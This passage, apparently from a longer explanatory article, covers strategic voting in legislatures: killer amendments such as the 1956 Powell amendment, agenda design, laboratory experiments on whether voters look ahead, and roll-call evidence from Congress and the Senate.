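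The same method gives a misleading answer for the Brexit votes of March 2019. Two trees fit nearly all the votes in the British parliament's first sequence of ballots. But both imply that the members who most wanted to rule out a no-deal exit permanently would rather have left without a deal than ruled it out only for the planned date. Kleiner and Moldovanu conclude that the agenda was probably not convex. Theresa May, the prime minister, had put her compromise deal to a vote while more extreme outcomes were still possible, hoping that each side would accept it for fear of the outcome the other side wanted. The deal failed by 391 to 242.

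Even when the options run clearly from left to right, the sincere vote may not be the best vote if members change their minds during the voting. In 1919, the Weimar assembly chose a German flag from four proposals, which ran from left to right: red; black, red and gold; a compromise that added a modified version of the old imperial flag for the fleet; and the imperial black, white and red. The assembly rejected red first, then rejected the imperial flag by 190 to 111, and then adopted the compromise by 211 to 90. *Voting on the flag of the Weimar Republic* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2024) explains the compromise by supposing that members cared about one another's opinions and learned about them from each ballot.

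*Voting with Interdependent Values* (Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues, 2022) showed that with such voters a successive agenda can miss the Condorcet winner even if it puts the extremes first, because each ballot reveals support in only one direction. In the paper's basic model, where each member leans either left or right, an amendment agenda that pairs the two most extreme alternatives at each stage does find the Condorcet winner, provided that the chair announces the count after every ballot.

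## Can opponents kill a bill by amending it?

Legislators sometimes vote for an amendment they dislike because they expect it to defeat the bill. The bill has majority support as drafted, but its opponents help add a provision that some of its supporters cannot accept. Those supporters then vote against the amended bill, and it fails. Political scientists call such a provision a killer amendment.

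Some writers use "killer amendment" more loosely, for any amendment that makes a bill with majority support fail, whatever the amendment's sponsor wanted. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) sets out three conditions for this. Here *S* is the status quo, *P* is the bill as proposed, and *A* is the amended bill.

- *P* beats *S*. Otherwise the bill would have failed anyway.
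- *A* beats *P*. Otherwise the legislature rejects the amendment.
- *S* beats *A*. Otherwise the amended bill passes, and the amendment has only changed it.

Together these conditions form a majority cycle. The cycle runs the other way in the committee of three from earlier sections, where the status quo would beat the original bill but lose to the amended one, so the amendment could save the bill but not kill it.

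### Why looking ahead should stop it

The political scientists James Enelow and David Koehler argued in 1980 that a killer amendment cannot succeed if members know one another's preferences and look ahead. Suppose three members with these rankings vote first on the amendment, and then on whichever version of the bill has won.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *P* | *A* | *S* |
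| Middle | *S* | *P* | *A* |
| Worst | *A* | *S* | *P* |

These are the committee's rankings with the two versions of the bill swapped, and member 2 is in voter 1's position. Sincere voters adopt the amendment and then reject the amended bill, which gives member 2 their worst result. If member 2 looks ahead and votes against the amendment, the original bill passes.

The same holds with any number of amendments, since voters who look ahead keep the status quo, when it is voted on last, only if it beats every proposal. More amendments may still replace the bill with a version its supporters like less.

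The argument holds only if the status quo comes last. Suppose the same three members vote first between *S* and *P*, then between the winner and *A*. On the second ballot, *A* would defeat *P* but lose to *S*, so the first ballot is in effect a choice between *A* and *S*. Members 1 and 3 choose *S*, and *P* fails, though it would have passed without *A* on the agenda.

### How it can succeed without a cycle

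If some members don't look ahead, a killer amendment can work even when the bill is a Condorcet winner. Suppose members now rank the options as follows.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *S* | *P* | *A* |
| Middle | *P* | *S* | *P* |
| Worst | *A* | *A* | *S* |

Member 1 wants no change (*S*), member 2 wants the bill as it stands (*P*), and member 3 wants a stronger bill (*A*). The alternatives lie on a line in the order *S*, *P*, *A*, and *P* beats each of the others by two votes to one.

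Suppose the members use a successive agenda that puts *P* first, then *A*, with *S* as the default. Members 1 and 3 sincerely vote against *P*, member 1 hoping for *S* and member 3 hoping for *A*, so the bill fails two to one. *A* then fails by the same margin, and existing law stands. If nobody had proposed *A*, members 2 and 3 would have passed the bill. Member 1 therefore has reason to propose *A*, even though it is member 1's last choice.

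Under an amendment agenda, member 1 also has to vote insincerely, like the voter in the previous section who gained by supporting their worst alternative. Members 1 and 3 adopt the amendment, and members 1 and 2 then reject the amended bill. Finocchiaro and Jenkins call this "ends against the middle" voting, because the two extremes combine against a moderate bill, one sincerely and the other strategically.

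| Agenda | All vote sincerely | Member 1 tries to kill the bill, and the others vote sincerely | All look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive: *P*, *A*, *S* | *S* | *S* | *P* |
| Amendment: *P* against *A*, winner against *S* | *P* | *S* | *P* |
| Successive: *A*, *P*, *S* | *P* | *P* | *P* |

The bill is safe in the last row because that agenda is convex, so sincere votes are also the best votes. In the other two rows, only member 3 can save it, by giving up on *A* and supporting *P*.

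Member 3 might fail to do so because they misjudge how the others will vote. Suppose member 3 values *P* exactly halfway between *A* and *S*. Voting for *A* over *P* is then worthwhile if *A* has a better than even chance of beating *S*. If member 3 wrongly believes that it does, their vote will help to kill the bill.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins doubt that such mistakes matter much in Congress, where party leaders and senior colleagues can warn members that an amendment threatens a bill. If they are right, most successful killer amendments must depend on members who know the danger and vote for the amendment anyway.

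### The Powell amendment

The best-known example is an amendment by Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democrat who represented Harlem in the US House. The House's *The Uphill Battle for Civil Rights on Capitol Hill* traces it to 1946, when Powell added an anti-discrimination rider to a school lunch bill that became law. That version accepted segregated schools and required equal funding for Black and white students. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against public school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. From 1955 Powell vowed to attach a stronger rider to every education bill, denying federal money to schools that stayed segregated.

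The House was then considering a bill to help states build schools. Many members agreed with Powell's aim but thought the bill was very unlikely to pass with his amendment. *The Powell Amendment*, a student newspaper article from March 1956, described the bill as stuck in the House Rules Committee because of the amendment. William Dawson of Chicago, another of the few Black members of the House, opposed the amendment because he expected it to lose the bill support. Powell answered the critics in June, urging northern Democrats not to let the party's southern wing block the bill.

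Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that the House adopted the amendment on July 5, 1956, by 225 to 192. The House then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194, so at least 31 members who had voted for the amendment did not vote for the amended bill. Dawson said the result "vindicated my judgement".

Powell wanted the amendment for its own sake, so if it killed the bill, it was a killer amendment only in the looser sense. But opponents of school aid could support the amendment in the hope of defeating the bill. William Riker made the episode famous as an example of how a minority can defeat what a majority wants. In his account, most members wanted school aid, and the amendment split them.

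| Group | Ranking | Vote on the amendment | Vote on the amended bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Democrats who wanted aid without desegregation | *P S A* | No | No |
| Members who wanted both aid and desegregation | *A P S* | Yes | Yes |
| Opponents of aid, voting sincerely | *S A P* | Yes | No |
| Opponents of aid, voting strategically | *S P A* | Yes | No |

The last two rows show the same votes. The House could have had a majority cycle if the opponents of aid truly preferred the amended bill to the original, but there may have been no cycle if they disliked the amended bill most and voted for the amendment only to sink the bill. Mackie (2003) points out in *Democracy Defended* that Riker's first version of the story offered both possibilities. Riker's second version dropped the cycle and revised the estimates of how many members held each ranking.

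Neither version explains why the members in the second row voted for the amendment. They could have saved the bill by voting against it, as member 2 can in the example with the cycle. Riker answered that their constituents would not have tolerated such a vote.

### Did the amendment kill the bill?

The House never voted in 1956 on the bill without the amendment, so the roll calls do not show whether it would have passed. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers (1990), John Gilmour (2001) and Mackie used different methods but all questioned Riker's assumption that most southern Democrats had supported the original bill. If enough of them opposed it, *S* would have beaten *P* as well as *A*, and the amendment would not have changed the outcome. There would also have been no cycle, and Gilmour called his article an "obituary" for it. Krehbiel and Rivers concluded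 more broadly that there was little evidence of strategic voting in Congress.

Mackie points to 1957, when the House considered another school bill. The House rejected an anti-segregation amendment, according to the Clarence Mitchell Papers' *1957-1960 Congressional Action on Civil Rights Legislation*, and then voted 208 to 203 to kill the bill by striking its enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal force. Mackie finds that the same members who had failed to vote strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 voted strategically against the 1957 one. If their constituents had prevented such a vote in 1956, they should have prevented it in 1957 too.

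That objection to Riker's second version is strong but not conclusive. The 1956 vote came four months before an election, when members had more reason to worry about how a vote would look. The defeat of the unamended bill in 1957 is also evidence that school aid had no majority in 1956, but weak evidence, because the margin was five votes and an election had changed the membership.

The most direct evidence favours Riker. Before the 1956 vote, Democratic whips, who count votes for the party's leaders, asked members how they would vote on the school bill alone. In 2003 C. Lawrence Evans and colleagues reported that the whips had listed many southern Democrats as "yes" or "leaning yes", enough for the bill to pass easily. Some members might have changed their minds before voting. Still, the counts concern the choice between *P* and *S*, which the House never made, and Finocchiaro and Jenkins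 regard them as solid support for the claim that the amendment killed the bill.

In *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*, Clinton and Meirowitz (2003) tried to infer from the votes whether members foresaw this. Their statistical model places members and outcomes on a map with two dimensions, one for left-right position and one for views on civil rights. In the model, members tend to vote for the outcome closer to their own position. If they expected the amended bill to fail, adopting the amendment was the same outcome to them as defeating the bill, so the two should occupy the same point on the map.

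Clinton and Meirowitz estimated these points from 452 roll calls, including five on school aid between 1956 and 1960. They let the points differ among Republicans, southern Democrats and other Democrats. For both groups of Democrats, the point for adopting the amendment lay far from the point for defeating the bill. For Republicans, the two points matched on civil rights but not on the left-right dimension. Requiring the points to coincide made the model fit the votes much worse.

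Clinton and Meirowitz conclude that the votes provide no strong evidence that members expected the amendment to sink the bill. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings members had heard for months. Their model estimates expectations from votes, so it cannot easily distinguish a member who expected the amended bill to pass from one who expected it to fail but supported the amendment for other reasons. The estimates for Democrats were also imprecise, which the two suggest may reflect disagreement within each group.

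In the Congress of 1959–60, the House again added a Powell amendment to a school-aid bill, but this time it passed the bill, 206 to 189.

### Votes that members can defend at home

Members may knowingly vote for a killer amendment because they must justify their votes to constituents. In *Farquharson and Fenno* (1985), Denzau, Riker and Shepsle describe legislators as acting in two arenas. In the chamber, a vote matters for its effect on the result. In elections, constituents may also reward or punish the position it expresses, whatever its effect. Farquharson's theory covers the chamber, while Richard Fenno studied how members of Congress present themselves in their districts. Denzau, Riker and Shepsle argue that some members apparently voted strategically on the Powell amendment, while others who could equally well have done so did not.

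In a large legislature, even a little trouble with voters at home can outweigh the small chance that one vote changes the result. Suppose a northern Democrat ranks the alternatives *A P S* and expects the amended bill to fail. Getting a school bill is worth 100 times as much to this member as avoiding the trouble of explaining a vote against desegregation. Voting against the amendment is then worthwhile only if the chance of being pivotal is more than 1 in 100. The amendment passed by 33 votes, so no single member could have defeated it. It would have failed by 208 to 209 if 17 of its supporters had switched sides.

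Mackie notes that Riker's explanation seems to require irrational constituents, because they would be punishing a vote that served their own aims. But constituents may lack the information to judge that vote. A vote against the Powell amendment looks the same whether the member is trying to protect the school bill or opposes desegregation. To tell the difference, constituents would have to know which votes came next and how they were likely to go.

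In *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, Jenkins and Munger (2003) ask why some killer amendments succeed when theory suggests that all should fail, and point to political limits on sophisticated voting. They argue that a likely killer splits the majority party and concerns an issue that constituents watch closely. The issue must also be "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion about it without knowing much about politics. Members are freer to vote against an amendment on a technical subject, because few constituents will notice or object.

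### Stopping the amendment through the agenda

A majority that doesn't want to rely on strategic votes can use its control of the agenda. Its leaders may be able to keep the amendment from coming to a vote, and they can also change the order of voting. In the example with rankings *S P A*, *P S A* and *A P S*, the bill fails under the successive agenda if it comes up before the amended version, and passes if it comes up after.

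A presiding officer used the agenda in this way in the Reichstag, the German parliament, in 1928. *A Nazi "Killer" Amendment* (Kleiner and Moldovanu, 2018) describes how the Nazi party, which then held only 12 seats, tried to defeat a motion of toleration for the new government. Such a motion lets a government continue without parliament declaring full support for it. The Nazis combined a motion of their own with a plan for the order of voting. The Communists, their bitterest opponents, went along with it because they also wanted the government to fall. Together the two parties could have defeated the toleration motion, but the president of the Reichstag stopped the plan with a procedural move of his own.

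Nobody in the government's majority had to vote against a proposal they preferred. The case also fits Kleiner and Moldovanu's theoretical finding that the chances of a killer amendment depend on the voting procedure.

### How often it happens

Members of Congress complain about killer amendments far more often than such amendments succeed. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killers in the two Congresses from 1993 to 1996. None caused the defeat of its bill, and identifiable strategic voting was extremely rare.

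By the early 2000s, scholars had proposed only five cases in the history of Congress in which opponents killed a bill by amending it. Jenkins and Munger added two of these, both from the years after the Civil War.

| Amendment | Bill | What the amendment concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmot Proviso, 1846 | Money for negotiations with Mexico | Banning slavery in territory gained from Mexico |
| Sumner amendment, 1872 | Amnesty for former Confederates | Civil rights |
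| College of William and Mary amendment, 1872–73 | Compensation for the college | Race |
| DePew amendment, 1902 | Direct election of senators | Federal supervision of elections |
| Powell amendment, 1956 | Aid for building schools | School desegregation |

All five concerned race, which split the parties and was easy for constituents to follow. Not everyone accepts the list, and Mackie also disputes Riker's accounts of the Wilmot and DePew cases. The College of William and Mary case provides more direct evidence than the others because the original bill came to a vote two months after the amended one failed. For the others, historians have to infer whether the bill would have passed unamended.

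Scholars had found these cases more or less by accident, so Finocchiaro and Jenkins systematically searched the House's recorded votes from 1953 to 2004. They began with every measure that failed on its final vote and discarded those that did not fit the pattern of a killer amendment.

| Test | Measures left |
|---|---|
| The House defeated the measure on a recorded final vote | 134 |
| It had first adopted at least one amendment by recorded vote | 26 |
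| The votes depended on two dimensions of conflict in the way the theory requires | 20 |
| The amendment and the final vote divided the House in sufficiently different ways | 8 |
| Contemporary accounts also suggested a killer amendment | At most 5 |

They looked for two dimensions because a cycle cannot arise when members have single-peaked preferences on one line. An amendment that merely strengthens or weakens a bill along the existing line of conflict should divide members much as the bill does. The Powell amendment passed every statistical test and was the only case they rated "likely" at that stage, while the others needed closer study.

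In 1974, for example, the House added protections for farm workers to a sugar bill. Conservative Republicans, who had opposed the protections alongside southern Democrats, then voted against the bill, while many of the southerners supported it. In 1983 the House amended a spending bill to bar the use of its health-benefit funds for abortions, except when the mother's life was in danger. Liberal Democrats who would otherwise have supported the bill turned against it. The sponsors of the abortion amendment may well have cared more about the policy than about defeating the bill, so it would be a killer amendment in the looser sense.

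All the likely cases date from before the mid-1980s, when the majority party's leaders began to restrict more tightly which amendments could reach the floor. Finocchiaro and Jenkins therefore suggest that the best way to understand a successful killer amendment is as a failure by those leaders to control the agenda.

The search could have missed some cases. It excluded amendments that passed without a recorded vote, and House rules before the 1970s made recorded votes on amendments much rarer. It also excluded bills killed by the ends voting against the middle, which can happen with only one dimension, although the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal had found little systematic evidence of this. Above all, the leaders of a majority may never bring a bill to the floor if they expect a killer amendment, in which case there is no roll call to count.

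One of the few possible examples from outside the United States comes from the assembly that wrote Denmark's constitution in 1849. The assembly considered a clause that would have invalidated any law to the extent that it conflicted with the constitution. A. F. Tscherning, a member, apparently tried to defeat the clause by proposing to limit it to laws "hitherto issued". With that limit, the courts could have struck down old laws but not new ones, which left supporters of judicial review with little reason to vote for the clause. The clause failed, and no Danish court declared an act of parliament unconstitutional until 1999.

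## Do real voters look ahead?

Some voters look ahead. In laboratory committees, people new to voting by agenda mostly vote sincerely, but more of them look ahead as they gain practice and see how the later ballots go. Most studies of legislatures have found little strategic voting, but one study of the US House found strong evidence of it, and researchers disagree about the Senate.

In laboratory tests of whether voters look ahead, experimenters know what each voter wants because they set how much each outcome pays, but the voters play for a few dollars and answer to nobody. Legislators have careers at stake, but researchers must infer their preferences, often from the same votes they are trying to explain.

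### How experimenters give voters preferences

To recreate the committee with the majority cycle, an experimenter might promise voter 1 $12 if the group chooses *a*, $8 if it chooses *b* and $2 if it chooses *c*, and promise the other two members different amounts. The economist Charles Plott began using such payments to study committees in the early 1970s, according to Palfrey's *Experiments in Political Economy* (2014). The options usually have neutral labels so that subjects' own opinions about taxes or defence do not affect their votes.

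Payments do not control everything subjects care about. In an experiment Palfrey describes, Eavey and Miller set up three-person committees in which the outcome predicted for self-interested members differed from the one that gave everybody a reasonable payment. The committees chose the fair outcome eight times out of ten. Salant and Goodstein later explained such results without appealing to fairness, by proposing that people ignore small differences in payment. So a vote that looks like a miscalculation, or like foresight, may have another cause.

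### The flying club

The best-known agenda experiment began with a real decision by a large flying club about which aircraft to keep for its members. Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to the club. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, with strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine designed an agenda to produce the fleet they favoured, and the club chose that fleet.

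The outcome of one meeting could have been luck, so Plott and Levine tested their method on paid committees. They concluded from the results that the club's choice was not an accident.

Under Plott and Levine's agenda, members chose between sets of fleets, and a member who does not know how the others will vote can compare two sets in different ways. Their model therefore assumes that each voter picks at random from several decision rules. Suppose a member values four fleets, *p*, *q*, *r* and *t*, at 10, 0, 7 and 5.

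| How the member compares the sets | {*p*, *q*} against {*r*, *t*} | {*p*, *r*} against {*q*, *t*} |
|---|---|---|
| By the best fleet in each | {*p*, *q*} | {*p*, *r*} |
| By the worst fleet in each | {*r*, *t*} | {*p*, *r*} |
| By the average | {*r*, *t*}, by 6 to 5 | {*p*, *r*} |

This member likes *p* best, but under the first agenda votes to keep it only if they judge each side by its best fleet. An agenda setter who wants to eliminate *p* can therefore pair it with a fleet that *p*'s supporters hate. Under the second agenda, the member votes for *p*'s side whichever rule they use.

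None of these rules involves forecasting the next ballot. The experiments show that an agenda can steer a group whose members vote by such rules, but not how many people would look ahead if they knew enough. The club's members knew little about one another's preferences over several hundred fleets. Levine and Plott's companion article, *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, notes that groups often narrow their options informally, through a committee, a chair or common consent, before voting by a fixed procedure. This gives an agenda setter influence even over voters who foresee every ballot.

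### Learning from the last meeting

Researchers began to test sophisticated voting directly in the 1980s, with mixed early results. Wilson and Pearson (1987), in *Evidence of sophisticated voting in a committee setting*, combined theory with experiments. Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, tested the common presumption that legislators and school board members vote strategically, for which they saw little evidence outside the theory. Their experiments, which used a simplified agenda, did not support the claim that sophisticated voting is everywhere.

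Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, had committees make decisions through a fixed series of two-way votes. Subjects voted sincerely at first and more strategically as they gained experience. Keeping members' preferences the same from one meeting to the next did more to bring about strategic voting than announcing how many members had each set of preferences.

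The announcement gives voters all the information they need. When the committee with the cycle votes by amendment agenda in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, voter 1 could work out from the announcement that *c* would defeat *a* and that *b* would defeat *c*, but would have to think of doing so. Repeating the vote makes this calculation unnecessary. After voting for *a*, seeing it lose to *c*, and collecting the smallest payment, voter 1 can do no worse by voting for *b* at the next meeting, even without having seen *b* face *c*.

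Eckel and Holt's results are better evidence of learning than of foresight. A voter who looked ahead would cast the sophisticated vote in the first meeting, but their subjects mostly voted sincerely then. A subject who switched to *b* after a bad meeting may only have been trying something else.

Their subjects' progress also makes the agenda setter's job harder. Eckel and Holt note that a setter can control the result if the setter knows whether the voters are sincere or strategic. The committee with the cycle shows why the setter needs this information.

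| Alternative that comes last in the amendment agenda | Result with sincere voters | Result with sophisticated voters |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *c* |
| *b* | *b* | *a* |
| *c* | *c* | *b* |

No order gives the same result with beginners as with voters who look ahead. A setter who wants *c* and faces beginners should put *c* last. But if the committee keeps meeting and voter 1 learns to look ahead, *b* wins under that order, and the setter should put *a* last instead.

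### Counting the votes that matter

The share of sophisticated votes in an experiment can mislead, because most votes are the same whether or not the voter looks ahead. When all three members of the committee look ahead under the order *a*, *b*, *c*, five of their six votes over the two ballots are also sincere, and only voter 1's first vote is not. Sincere voting would therefore explain 83 per cent of the votes, although everyone was looking ahead. The useful measure is how often people in voter 1's position vote for *b* on the first ballot.

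A committee's decisions can also mislead, because they exaggerate whatever its members usually do. In the nine-member version of the committee, with three members holding each ranking, *b* wins the first ballot only if at least two of voter 1's group vote for it. If each member of that group looks ahead with probability *p*, independently of the others, *b* wins with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. That is 16 per cent when *p* is one quarter and 84 per cent when *p* is three quarters.

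### Imagining a vote and seeing one

People learn more from watching a ballot than from having the means to predict it. An experiment that Esponda and Vespa published in 2014 suggests that this is because people reason poorly about events they have to imagine. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes the design. Each subject voted for red or blue alongside two computers, and earned $2 if the majority chose the correct colour. When red was correct, both computers voted red. When blue was correct, each computer sometimes voted blue and sometimes red.

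A subject's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, and they could disagree only when blue was correct. The best plan was therefore to vote blue every time. When subjects voted at the same time as the computers, 22 per cent did so. When subjects saw the computers' votes first, 76 per cent voted blue whenever the computers had split. Subjects had to make the same inference in both cases, but when they voted at the same time as the computers, they had to imagine the split.

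Standard game theory predicts that subjects will vote blue in both versions, so it cannot explain the gap. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* proposes a theory in which people draw correct conclusions from moves they have observed but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical moves.

Esponda and Vespa caution that "strategic" means something different in elections where voters already know what they want. Their subjects had to infer a fact from other votes, as a juror does, while a voter in an agenda has to forecast a later majority. But an agenda voter also has to reason about a ballot that has not happened, and may have the same trouble doing so. The other voters in the experiment were computers that followed known rules, so uncertainty about other people can't explain the subjects' mistakes. Members of a real committee would face that uncertainty too.

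### When later votes are costly or other people repay favours

Subjects seem to think further ahead when the next vote has an obvious cost. Palfrey also describes a 1991 experiment in which Herzberg and Wilson charged every member a fixed fee each time the committee adopted a new proposal. Suppose a proposal would raise a member's payment from 10 to 12, the fee is 1, and the member expects the committee to replace the new policy with one that pays 8. Voting yes then leaves the member with 6, which is 8 less two fees, instead of the 10 from voting no.

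Herzberg and Wilson found more caution of this kind than sincere voting would produce. With the fees in place, outcomes were more scattered, and some committees never left a poor starting policy. Palfrey takes this as a sign that subjects anticipated the consequences of current votes, though risk aversion may also have played a part. These committees had no fixed agenda, so members had to guess both what others would propose and how others would vote.

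When members vote on a series of separate proposals, looking ahead can also mean expecting a favour in return. Suppose there are three members and three proposals, and from each proposal a different member gains 5 while the other two lose 1 each. If all three pass, everybody gains 3. But selfish members would reject the last proposal if they lose from it, because no later vote remains in which the favour could be returned. Members who foresee this would have no reason to support the second proposal in the hope of a favour on the third, so the second would fail too, and then the first for the same reason.

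Real subjects do trade votes in such series. Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, found that committee members formed coalitions that favoured the early proposals, both when the order was given and when a chair chose it. Chairs ordered the proposals to their own advantage and suffered little punishment for it, partly because they returned support more often than ordinary members did.

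The subjects may have thought ahead even though they did not behave as a theory of purely selfish voters predicts. Someone who helps pass an early proposal, correctly expecting a grateful colleague to support them in return, predicts the later ballots better than a theorist who assumes voters are purely selfish.

### Experiments with several options on one ballot

Much of the newer laboratory work concerns elections in which voters choose among several candidates at once. Martinelli and Palfrey (2018) survey this work, along with experiments on turnout, juries and bargaining, in *Communication and Information in Games of Collective Decision*. They conclude that strategic voting is pervasive. Voters try to respond well to what others are doing, even if their behavior does not match the theory's exact numerical predictions.

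In an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, fourteen voters chose among three candidates. Six supported *C*. The other eight ranked *C* last and were split equally between *A* and *B*. If everyone votes sincerely, *C* wins with six votes to four each for *A* and *B*, although a majority prefers either rival to *C*. When the researchers added a poll before the election, *C* won much less often, because the poll helped supporters of *A* and *B* settle on one of the two.

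Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, used three options that could form a majority cycle. They also found strategic voting, and the amount depended partly on what voters knew about the distribution of preferences.

These subjects face a different problem from voters in an agenda. A supporter of *A* who switches to *B* has to guess how others are voting on the same ballot, and a poll gives direct information about that. Voter 1 has to work out the next ballot and reason back from it, and Eckel and Holt's results suggest that public information helps less there. We therefore can't infer the rate of strategic voting under an agenda from the high rates in these elections.

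### Why roll calls seldom settle the question

A roll call records how each member voted, but not what the member wanted or expected. Sincere and sophisticated voters with the same preferences vote the same way on the last ballot, so only earlier ballots can distinguish them. Even then, their votes differ only if a member's preferred side would lead to a result the member likes less. This doesn't happen when the agenda is convex or, as Austen-Smith showed, when people avoid proposing things that would fail later.

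Kleiner and Moldovanu suggest that convex agendas are one reason researchers have seldom found strategic voting. The same explanation fits Ladha's 200 roll calls, which ran in ideological order.

Researchers who lack direct evidence of preferences usually estimate them from many votes. They place members on a line so that, on each vote, those on one side of a dividing point vote yes and those on the other side vote no. The method assumes that votes reflect preferences. If a member wants a strong bill but often votes against strengthening amendments to improve the bill's chance of passing, the method will make that member look moderate. A researcher who then tests for strategic voting is comparing votes with estimates that strategic votes helped to shape.

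Votes that pit both ends against the middle should still show up as errors. Suppose that the 20 members furthest to the left and the 35 furthest to the right vote yes, and the 45 in between vote no. No single dividing point separates the yes votes from the no votes. The best one puts the 35 on the yes side and everybody else on the no side, and gets 20 votes wrong. If such coalitions were frequent, errors would cluster at the ends of the line.

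Poole and Rosenthal (1997) searched roll calls from across the history of Congress and found few coalitions of the two ends against the middle, which is good evidence that one form of strategic voting is uncommon. It is weaker evidence about members who vote with the moderates to save a bill, because their votes don't create such a coalition. Nor does a coalition of the ends prove that members voted strategically, since sincere voters can form one under a successive agenda.

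Party discipline also makes it harder to tell whether voters look ahead. Kleiner and Moldovanu list it among the explanations for the rarity of strategic voting, because a member who has to follow the party cannot vote strategically on their own. But the party itself can vote strategically. When 36 of 39 Swedish Social Democrats abstained together in the vote on the riflemen's grant, they may have been following a single party decision, which a statistical test that treated members as independent would have counted as 36 strategic decisions.

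### The minimum wage

Krehbiel and Rivers's *Congressional Roll Call Voting Strategies* (1985) applied a new test of voting strategies to minimum-wage legislation. Minimum-wage votes suit such a test because the options are amounts of money, which have an obvious order. Five years later, Krehbiel and Rivers published a sceptical study of the Powell amendment.

The opportunity to detect sophisticated voting can be narrow. Suppose the existing wage is $3.35 an hour, and the House votes first between $4.25 and $4.55 and then between the winner and the existing wage. Each member has an ideal wage and prefers whichever amount is closer to it. In the final vote, members whose ideal is above $3.80 prefer $4.25 to $3.35, and those whose ideal is above $3.95 prefer $4.55 to $3.35.

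If the median member's ideal is above $3.95, either increase would pass, so the first ballot decides between them and a sincere vote is best. If it is below $3.80, neither would pass and the first ballot does not affect the result. Looking ahead changes first votes only if the median member's ideal is between $3.80 and $3.95.

A presidential veto widens the opportunity for sophisticated voting. Suppose the president would sign $4.25 but veto $4.55. The larger increase then needs two thirds of the votes, so it will fail unless at least two thirds of members have ideals above $3.95. If it would fail, and the median member prefers $4.25 to $3.35, the first ballot is in effect a choice between $4.25 and $4.55's eventual result, $3.35.

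| Member's ideal wage | Sincere first vote | First vote of a member who looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3.80 | $4.25 | $4.55 |
| $3.80 to $4.40 | $4.25 | $4.25 |
| Above $4.40 | $4.55 | $4.25 |

The members who want the smallest increase vote for the largest, so that the president will veto it, and those who want the largest settle for the smaller.

The amounts come from 1989, when Congress passed an increase in the minimum wage from $3.35 to $4.55. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, and the House voted 247 to 178 to override, short of the two thirds required. An increase to $4.25 became law that November. *Sophisticated Voting in Supermajoritarian Settings* (Volden 1998) used the House votes on the increase to test the theory for vetoes and for cloture, the supermajority vote that ends a debate in the Senate. The test rejected sincere voting and supported sophisticated voting, even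 when voting that way had a downside for members.

Volden's own test found support for sophisticated voting, although Kleiner and Moldovanu list the article among the studies that found strategic voting rare. Volden does say that earlier support for sophisticated voting was sparse.

The history is harder to reconcile with a House full of far-sighted members, who would have accepted $4.25 at once on the example's assumptions. But members may have expected, correctly, that the smaller increase would still be available after a veto. In that case, voting for $4.55 first did little more harm to its supporters than delaying the increase by some months, and it forced the president to reject a pay rise in public. Whether a vote counts as far-sighted depends on what the researcher assumes would have followed, and one issue in one chamber cannot show how common far-sighted votes are.

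### Members who can change their votes

Members of Congress can usually change a vote until the chair announces the result. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo argued in 2010 that this rule alone makes sophisticated voting unlikely. In their model, legislators care about both the resulting policy and their own votes, which constituents can see.

Suppose five members vote on a pay rise that needs three votes. Each values the rise at 10 but loses 1 by voting for it in public. If nobody could revise a vote, three votes for and two against would be stable, since any supporter who switched would lose the rise. If members can revise, every supporter is tempted to switch to no and leave one of the two opponents, who also want the money, to switch to yes. If all five vote no, nobody can pass the rise by switching alone.

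*Sincere versus sophisticated voting when legislators vote sequentially* (Groseclose and Milyo, 2013) restates the general result that when legislators can change their votes after seeing the others', the only possible equilibrium is one in which they all ignore their policy preferences and vote as if they were not pivotal. Members should therefore tend to vote sincerely, as most studies of Congress suggest they do. "Sincerely" here means for the side a member would like to be on, so five members can all vote against a pay rise that all five want.

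The 2013 article then changes one rule, so that members vote in a fixed order and cannot change their votes. In the pay example, the first two members can safely vote no. The remaining three each know that the rise will fail without them, so they vote yes, and it passes. In general, an alternative wins under this rule exactly when a majority prefers it as policy. Groseclose and Milyo suggest that sophisticated voting would become common if Congress adopted the rule.

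The argument explains why members might know exactly what will happen and still vote as if they didn't. It leaves out pressure from party leaders, who often lobby individual members while a vote is open. In November 2003, Republican leaders kept a House vote on Medicare drug coverage open for almost three hours, until the last members they needed switched, knowing that their votes were decisive. The bill passed by 220 to 215.

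### The Senate's alphabetical roll call

The Senate calls its roll in alphabetical order. If senators reason backward from the end of the list, those near the beginning should behave like the first two members in the pay example. They can vote according to their states' wishes or their own opinions and leave colleagues further down to provide the party's majority. A senator's surname has little to do with their politics, so the order is close to a natural experiment.

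Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby tested whether senators look ahead in *Backward Induction in the Wild*. They found that senators early in the voting order were less likely to vote with the majority of their party than those near the end, and attributed the difference to senators looking ahead. If they are right, senators vote strategically on a large scale. Their test does not require estimating any senator's preferences.

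Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress?*, looked for the same pattern in recent congresses, the House, three state legislatures, and again in the Senate with a design better able to detect a small effect. Zelizer did not find it in any of them. Zelizer also repeated the original analysis and identified several limitations that cast doubt on its result.

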